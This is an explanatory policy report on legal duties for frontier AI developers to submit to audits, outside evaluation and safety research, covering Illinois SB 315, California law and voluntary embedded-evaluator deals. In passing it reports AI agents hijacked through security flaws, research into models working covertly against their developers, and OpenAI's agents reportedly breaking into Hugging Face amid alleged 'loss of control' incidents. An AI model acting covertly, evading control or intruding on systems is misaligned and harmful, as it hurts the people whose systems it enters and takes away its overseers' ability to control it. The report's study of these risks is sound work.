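# Mandatory safety evaluation and safety research for frontier AI developers

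## What would developers be required to do, and who would check it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some laws require, and many bills would require, these companies to let outsiders check how dangerous their models are or how well the companies manage the danger. A few proposals go further and would require the companies to contribute a set amount of money, staff time or computing power to AI safety research. Any such legal duty is a safety-work obligation.

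Lawmakers are concerned with rare but very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model might do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. European rules cover similar risks and add large-scale manipulation.

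### Which companies count

Researchers tend to define frontier AI by what the models can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined it as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

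Neither definition tells a company, before it starts training, whether a law will apply to it. Legislators therefore mostly use proxies that a company can read off its own books. The commonest is compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Revenue or spending tests then spare smaller firms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, covers the main versions:

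| Law or bill | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 operations for the strictest duties | None |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue for the strictest duties |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 operations | At least $100 million in training cost |
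| Michigan HB 4668 (pending) | None | More than $5 million in compute for the model, and more than $100 million on models over 12 months |

These thresholds cover very few companies. Using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, above the European threshold but below the American one. The count of three is probably too low, since it depends on outsiders' guesses about training runs. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the evaluation non-profit METR's guide for laboratory staff, also lists Google and Anthropic among the developers that Californian and European rules govern.

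Compute also becomes a less reliable proxy as AI development changes. Brundage and colleagues point out that early rules focused on pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, but later reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses when it answers have both grown in importance. The Illinois definition counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning but not the power used in answering. When he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the separate concern that smaller, specialized models might turn out just as dangerous as the expensive ones. The EU addresses this by letting its AI Office apply the strictest duties to a model below the threshold or exempt one above it. In California, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions still fit, according to Mondaq's *California Moves To Regulate Frontier AI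 With A Focus On Catastrophic Risk*. Any threshold will still burden some harmless companies and miss some dangerous ones, so lawmakers have to decide which error is worse.

### Four duties that people run together

Most of these laws center on the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, describes the tests for them, and lists the safeguards the company will apply if a model reaches a given level of capability. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since required large developers to publish one, and California can fine a company that breaks its own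 framework.

A law could then add any of four further duties.

A mandate could require developers to undergo an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organization to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. The standard may be a statute, an industry norm or the developer's own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risk.

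A second possible duty is external evaluation, in which people from outside the company run the model, measure what it can do, and try to get past its safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act, commits its signatories to this for new models. There are exceptions, for instance when the new model is as safe as an earlier one or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

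Safety research aims to produce new knowledge, such as a way to detect that a model is deceiving its operators or a safeguard that withstands a determined attacker. It has no pass or fail result, and it may produce nothing useful. Some researchers have called on companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on it. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found that all of them included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but not all included safety research.

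Finally, a law could make developers pay for evaluation or research that other people carry out, usually through a levy, which is a compulsory payment into a fund that someone else spends. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy might pay for a large expansion of AI auditing, though they find the evidence on funding models too thin to recommend one. Unlike a developer that hires its own auditor, a developer that pays a levy doesn't choose who does the work or get a service in return.

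These are easy to confuse. The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. CSIS, in an otherwise careful comparison, lists this audit as a mandate for third-party model evaluation, which would be broader.

### How a company can pass an audit while the risk stays unknown

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to ask each new model 200 questions about dangerous biology before release, and to add safeguards if it answers more than 60 per cent correctly. The model answers 45 per cent correctly. Staff log the result, a senior manager approves it, and the company publishes a summary. An auditor reads the logs, interviews the staff and correctly concludes that the company did everything it had promised.

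But the 200 questions tested only recall, not whether the model could coach a beginner through laboratory work, given a search engine and several weeks of conversation. Nobody at the company tested that, and checking it wasn't part of the auditor's job, so the company passed its audit without reducing the uncertainty about how dangerous the model is.

The Illinois Act leaves room for this outcome. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the state of its internal controls, and the audit's own methods and conflicts of interest. None of this requires the auditor to run a model or judge whether the developer's tests were adequate. Auditors have a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, so a good one might well notice weak tests and mention them, but the Act does not require it. Existing frameworks make the problem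 worse because their commitments are often too vague to violate easily. Brundage and colleagues observe that frameworks often set the bar for unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of safeguards only vaguely.

External evaluation also has gaps. Testers may learn a lot about one model without learning whether the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, or whether managers overrule the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company, both checking claims and evaluating systems.

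### How a law can fix an amount

Whichever duty lawmakers choose, they must also decide how much of it they want, and the unit matters more than one might expect.

Frequency is the simplest requirement to set, such as an audit every year and a summary every quarter. Regulators can enforce it by checking dates. It does not determine the amount of work, because a yearly audit could take one accountant a week or a team six months.

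The European Code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release, according to Kodama and Chen. A minimum number of days only partly determines how much testing gets done, because at eight hours a day, twenty days amount to 160 hours of work for one tester and 1,600 for ten. A minimum in staff hours would specify the amount of work, but it would require timesheets and count a novice's hour the same as a leading expert's.

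A safety spending requirement set as a share of the research budget would grow with the company. One per cent of a $5 billion budget is $50 million, and that would double if the budget did. But someone would have to decide which salaries count as safety research and whether the budget includes the cost of data centres. A share of compute raises a similar difficulty. Developers use chips both to train models and to serve customers, so the amount set aside could vary greatly depending on which of these uses count towards the total. The law would also have to specify whether the developer's own staff or outsiders may use the reserved chips.

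An input quota requires developers to commit a set amount of money, hours or compute, regardless of the results. The audit duty enacted in the United States, in Illinois, requires an audit once a year. It is not an input quota, because it does not set how many hours or how much money must go into the audit, and it does not require any amount of safety research.

### Who decides what

There may be three other parties between the legislature that passes such a law and the developer that must obey it, and much of the disagreement about these laws is over which party should make which decision.

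Legislators decide who is covered, what the duty is, when it starts and what happens to a company that ignores it. A regulator then receives the reports, interprets the rules and enforces them. In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general share this role. In the EU, the European Commission carries it out through its AI Office.

An accrediting body decides who is competent and independent enough to do the checking. This is the part most often missing. The Illinois Act requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence" but sets up no body to certify it, so the developer is the first to judge an auditor's competence when it hires one. California regulates auditors but does not oblige developers to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, two laws of September 2026 create a compulsory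 register for people who sell certain AI audits and a voluntary, government-approved tier of independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Brundage and colleagues would add a body to supervise auditors, on the model of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

The evaluator or auditor chooses methods, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, law firms, security firms and specialist evaluators as possible compliance reviewers. The specialist evaluators are small organizations. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which focuses on deception by models, at 15 to 20. They guessed that the field of dedicated safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people in total.

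Two of the most important evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both originally called AI safety institutes. UK AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has substantially fewer resources. By mid-2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Developers take part in these tests voluntarily and have a large say in the terms.

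The Illinois Act leaves the developer considerable discretion. The developer writes the framework that the auditor will judge it against, and it selects and pays the auditor. It also decides whether to release the model, since a bad audit does not by itself stop a launch.

### From the calls of 2023 to the first mandate

In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that safety standards should include independent expert scrutiny of models. They discussed licensing, which OpenAI openly advocated at the time, as one way to enforce this. That autumn President Biden's executive order on AI introduced the compute threshold that most state bills later copied, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies signed voluntary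 safety commitments in which frameworks were central.

Making outside scrutiny a legal duty proved harder. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing and audits, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator to its successor, SB 53, in July 2025, then removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act began with a similar duty, which legislators dropped after fierce opposition. On outside evaluation, both laws now require large developers only to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. In Europe, the Code of Practice kept the duty, with its exceptions, and the Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

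Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies from January 2028 at the earliest. It is more modest than the proposal Anderljung and colleagues made three years before the Act was signed, which called for outside experts to examine the models. The Illinois auditor has to examine only whether the company complied with the Act and its own framework.

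## Why compel outside safety work instead of relying on voluntary commitments?

Several developers already let outsiders examine their models, though no law requires them to. People who want a legal duty have to explain why voluntary access isn't enough, and they usually start with who bears the losses when a model causes harm.

A developer that weighs only its own losses will do less testing than the public would want. It collects the revenue from its model, but if the model helps someone shut down a hospital network, most of the loss falls on people who never did business with the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could compensate the victims of a disaster that size.

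Competition makes this worse because thorough testing takes time, which a rival can use to win customers. Amodei calls the result a race to the bottom.

Customers and governments can't easily correct the problem, because they don't know what the developer knows. Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

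A review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much outside evaluation can matter. The company had set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and planned to have much stronger security and monitoring by then. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then gave METR eleven weeks inside the company to examine the claim, Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* After seeing internal test scores and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

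That was Cotra's reading, and the range is wide enough that Anthropic's August statement may have been right at the time. But much of the evidence came from models Anthropic had not released. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each have a model almost ready, and each can test it quickly or thoroughly. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

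If the companies launch together, each earns 500. If one launches first, it takes 200 from the other, so it earns 700 and the other earns 300. Thorough testing costs 50. A quickly tested model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would cost each company 2,000, even one that had tested its own model thoroughly, because customers and politicians would turn on the whole industry. Every quickly tested model therefore costs each company 100 on average. For simplicity, we assume that thorough testing removes the risk.

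| | B tests thoroughly | B tests quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A earns 450, B earns 450 | A earns 150, B earns 600 |
| **A tests quickly** | A earns 600, B earns 150 | A earns 300, B earns 300 |

Companies A and B each earn 150 more by testing quickly, whatever the other does. So both test quickly and earn 300 each, although both would rather have tested thoroughly and earned 450 each. This can happen even if both companies care about safety.

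A law that makes both companies test thoroughly brings each to 450. A fine would do the same if a company expects to lose more than 150 by skipping the tests. If the regulator catches only half the companies that skip them, the fine has to exceed 300. The law also has to define thorough testing well enough that a company can't satisfy it with the quick version.

The table leaves out the public's losses. If a disaster would cost the public $20 billion, two quickly tested models impose an expected cost of $2 billion on people who have no say in the decision. If a disaster would cost each company only 400 instead of 2,000, each would earn 460 when both test quickly and 450 when both test thoroughly. Both would then oppose the law, even though the danger to the public would be the same. Competition can explain why companies that want to test thoroughly don't, but the harm to outsiders is a reason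 to require thorough testing even when companies don't want to do it.

If companies tried to get the same result by agreement, each would still gain by cheating, so they would need someone to check compliance. The agreement might also break competition law. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate on pace needs an antitrust waiver from the US government.

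Amodei expects reputation to have more effect than it does in the example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which good practice attracts recruits and rivals copy it to compete for them. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This could work in the example if a reputation for thorough testing were worth more than 150 to each company. But recruits and customers can only reward good testing if they can recognize it, which again depends on what outsiders can see. The same essay also proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and evaluators inside companies.

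### What developers have done without a law

Developers have a mixed record of keeping voluntary commitments. In 2023 leading developers pledged to let the British government's institute test their models. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was uncertain whether OpenAI had given access before launch, according to *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024). OpenAI also promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time, but the team got 1 to 2 per cent, according to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026).

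Voluntary testing has also found real problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI built an attack that combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI's account is naturally favourable, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

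Anthropic's record is a harder test of voluntary commitments because the company has promised more than most. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of its kind, set stronger safeguards for each higher level of danger and committed Anthropic to define each level before its models reached the one below. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having defined level 4 in the detail it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic also said that its current policy defined capability thresholds for level 4, which was true, but the policy lacked the "warning sign evaluations" in the original commitment.

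The February 2026 rewrite went further. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The rewrite also made regular risk reports a central part of the policy, and METR later examined a claim from one of them, so the change did not simply weaken the policy. But it is what we would expect from the two-company example, because Anthropic kept the commitments that put it at little disadvantage against rivals and made the pause, which would put it at a greater disadvantage, depend on how far behind they were.

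### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices. Infobae reports that this access includes desks, badges, company computers and direct contact with staff. The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings just because it disliked them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only that "Dario is right".

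Anthropic has kept much of its promise. By October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

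Another evaluator, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group.

METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress, published on 5 November, gave the public information that no American law would have produced. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

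OpenAI has delivered much less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organizations, whose terms the blogger thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed. A second assessment awaits agreement on its scope.
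- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four assessors is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the evaluators in Amodei's proposal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that none of them have access to Slack, where employees talk to each other. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects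 to deepen the arrangements.

The agreements followed a dispute over contact with evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, dismissals like these could make other staff more careful about talking to outsiders.

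Thezvi is critical but still considers the four projects worthwhile. No law forced OpenAI to accept them, though it had agreed to independent assessment in a voluntary White House accord in September.

This record suggests that voluntary commitments produce uneven results. It doesn't support the stronger claim that companies do nothing unless a law compels them. Two companies made similar promises within a day or so of each other, but ten weeks later one was giving METR far wider access than the other was giving anyone. A law could set the same minimum for both, extend it to companies that promised nothing, and stop any of them from withdrawing. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that developers can withdraw from a voluntary system at any time.

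Legislation is slow, though, and voluntary arrangements can fill the gap. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have themselves asked companies for an independently verified pact on the pace of development. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the pact as an addition to government action.

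### Objections to compulsion

#### It would cost too much

For a frontier developer, the direct cost of outside assessment looks small. Apollo's project at OpenAI comes to two years of one person's work. If a year of an evaluator's time costs $500,000 with overheads, which is a guess, the project costs about $1 million. If a law required four such projects a year, and the developer's own staff spent as much time helping, the annual cost would be about $8 million. That is 1.6 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The estimate leaves out computing power, which could add a great deal.

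Governments would have to spend money too. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

Delay could easily cost more than the testing. In the two-company example, a late launch costs 200 and the tests cost 50. A duty that applies to all developers removes much of the cost of delay, because rivals have to wait too. Evaluators can also start work before a model is finished. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic evidently did not halt development, since METR found that progress had sped up.

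#### It would burden smaller companies

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The same $8 million would be 16 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 million. The usual solution is to exempt small firms, as the state laws do with a revenue threshold. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that this frees them from higher compliance burdens. Large customers might, for instance, ask every supplier for the assurances that the law requires only of the biggest. That is a reason to monitor small firms after a law takes effect, but it doesn't seem a good reason to exempt the largest.

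Suspicion of the large companies' motives is reasonable. Anthropic might want a law because it would rather test thoroughly but can't afford to be the only company that does. It might also want one because it can bear the cost more easily than a new competitor, and the same proposal could serve both aims.

#### Foreign rivals would gain

If the law binds A but not B, A earns 150 and B earns 600. American opponents of regulation fear this outcome with China as B. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

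A law can reduce the problem by applying to every developer that sells in a country, wherever it is based. Sexton proposes this for the United States. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would then face the same tests as OpenAI. The law would not cover models that a foreign company sells only elsewhere or that a foreign army uses. Amodei would rely on export controls on advanced chips and protection against model theft to keep the American lead, according to the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

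The strength of the objection depends on what the law requires. It is a serious argument against long delays that only one country imposes, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to admit evaluators who work while development continues.

#### The science is too immature

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He thought research alone might take decades to produce a mature understanding of the risks, and he wanted companies to adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them. A statute that names particular tests would make such revision harder, because companies might keep running those tests after better ones appeared.

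The science has not matured much since then. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations were becoming less accurate as systems grew more complex.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic saw a high risk that early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it supported laws that required only disclosure. By June 2026, he thought the risks had become clear enough to justify mandatory testing by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research.

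Clearer risks do not by themselves give evaluators better tests, so Amodei's reply answers only part of the objection. A better reply is that legislators do not need a perfect test to settle who gets access, for how long, and what evaluators may publish. The law can let evaluators choose their methods and change them as they learn, which would also leave room for the revision that Karnofsky wanted. The objection remains strong against a law that blocks a model because of its score on one fixed test.

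### What liability and incentives would leave undone

Governments could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause. In the two-company example, this works if liability adds at least $150 million to the expected losses of a company that tests quickly. With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the company would have to expect to pay victims more than $3 billion of the $20 billion in damage if one happened. If courts found against it only half the time, it would have to expect to pay more than $6 billion when it lost.

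A very rich company might be able to pay very large damages, but a smaller one would go bankrupt first, so damages beyond what it could pay would not deter it. Victims would also have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they have never seen. Compensation also comes only after the harm, which is little use if the harm is a pandemic.

California is now testing what the courts can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In one of them, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

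Liability and evaluation can support each other. Evaluators' records could help a court decide what a company knew, and Arbel argues that established good practice helps define "reasonable care" in negligence law.

Arbel mainly proposes rewarding developers with a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the American credit that encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. He argues that the credit could change how a research director assigns the next team of engineers, even at a rich company.

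A credit makes more sense for research that doesn't delay a launch than for testing before one. Even if the government refunded the full 50 that thorough testing costs in the example, each company would still earn 100 more by testing quickly, because the refund doesn't cover the sales it loses by launching late. To give a credit for safety research, the tax authority would have to distinguish it from ordinary work on better models. Arbel accepts that this is difficult, but thinks companies would have little reason to cheat for a modest subsidy.

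Arbel would also give developers with good safety records priority for government contracts, and offer customers a tax credit for using certified systems. In the example, a preference worth more than 150 to each company would make both test thoroughly. Arbel considers such rewards more realistic than mandates in the current US political climate, but he concedes that they may not raise every company to a high standard. A developer that didn't need the contracts could ignore that incentive. The government would also need someone to certify which systems qualified, so it would still have to find competent evaluators and get them access to the models.

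## What do enacted laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws on one template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three states require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious incidents to the state. Of the three, only Illinois will require an outside audit, starting in 2028, though California and New York both have proposals to add one. The European Union requires companies to test their most capable models, but the commitment to bring in outside testers is in a voluntary code.

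### Illinois: an audit every year from 2028

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 applies to large frontier developers, those above both the compute threshold and $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a parent company can't avoid the audit by putting its AI laboratory in a low-revenue subsidiary. A company that first passes $500 million during 2028 would become a large frontier developer in January 2029, and its audit duty would start 90 days later.

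The auditor works mainly from the framework, which a large developer must have in place from January 2028. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards should be.

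One of the ten subjects is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. The developer therefore has to address outside evaluation in its framework, and the value of the audit depends a good deal on what it writes. If it promises that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the law requires it to keep that promise, and the auditor has to check whether it did. The auditor has almost nothing to check if the developer promises outside testing only where it considers such testing useful.

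A company can also amend a promise, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would probably have allowed Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause.

#### What the auditor examines

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which governs the framework, the report a company publishes with each new model, and the summaries of internal risk it sends to the state, normally every three months. Under Section 10, a developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

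The ban on misleading statements could require an auditor to do much more than review documents. To judge whether a company misled the public by describing a model as low-risk, the auditor would have to examine the evidence for that description and might want more tests. But an auditor could also read the ban narrowly and only compare public statements with internal files. The Act doesn't specify which reading is right, so a lot will depend on what the first few auditors do.

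The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real power. This assessment may be the most useful thing an audit can add to model testing, because testing a model can't show how managers behave.

Incident reports come under a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. That is odd, because the Act lets developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting law instead, and one condition is that that law requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. The drafters may have meant the state audit to cover incident reporting too, but the audit duty as written does not.

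The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditors developed such standards mostly for financial accounts, and no settled equivalent exists yet for AI safety frameworks. So two competent auditors could do quite different amounts of work on the same company and both claim to have complied.

#### Independence, access and publication

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the result.

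The Act doesn't define "financial interest". It clearly rules out an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but less clearly one that earns much more from the developer for other work than for the audit. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, would be a hard case as its auditor. The Act also doesn't require a developer to change auditors after some number of years, or stop an auditor's staff from taking jobs at a company they have just examined.

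The auditor's right to see materials includes unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published, but the developer may impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises or restricting the notes they take. These rules make sense for a file that describes how to get past a model's safeguards, but a developer could also use them to slow an unwelcome audit.

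The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. In METR's work at Anthropic, the company redacted much of what METR considered its most useful evidence, which suggests that the public copy of an audit report could also omit a lot.

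The state may see no more of the audit report than the public does. The emergency management agency and the attorney general can ask for the report, but the audit provision entitles them only to a copy "with redactions". The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because another provision of the Act exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests. The attorney general might get one during a lawsuit. But an official who wants to know whether a company used a trade-secret claim to hide a serious finding has to start with the copy the company redacted.

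#### When the public will see a result

Most of the Act takes effect in January 2027. From then on, large developers must register with the state and share the cost of administering the law. This charge amounts to a small levy, but it doesn't fund outside evaluation.

The audit duty begins in January 2028. A developer must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. A company that never gets an audit risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

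Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a broader move from self-reporting to verification. A single law that hasn't yet produced an audit is weak evidence of such a move, but legislators and officials in the other two states have since made similar proposals.

### California: disclosure, and verifiers that nobody has to hire

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes most of the same duties as the Illinois law but does not require an audit. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law exempts those summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders see only what the company publishes.

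*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. That evidence can then inform stricter laws.

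So far the law has done more to promote disclosure than to check compliance. The attorney general can sue a company for violating its own framework, but nobody has a duty to look for violations. Officials would have to notice one in a published document or learn of it from an incident report or an employee. Singer and colleagues also think California needs stronger evaluation arrangements.

The threshold for reporting incidents limits what officials will learn. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the duty covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might not qualify. In September, the governor asked his advisers to consider extending the duty to such loss-of-control incidents, among other changes, according to TheWrap's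 *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

#### How SB 813 changed

SB 813, which sets up California's independent verification organizations, started as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Legislators then replaced the whole text with a plan for private AI regulators. They weakened that plan in later versions, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

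In the first AI version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations for renewable three-year terms. Each organization would have submitted a plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation, and models that act on their own or copy themselves out of the company's control. The organization would then have certified models and applications, and revoked the certification of any that fell short.

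Developers would have had a strong reason to apply, because they could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that proved its model had a valid certificate at the time of the injury could have defeated the claim even if the model had caused the harm.

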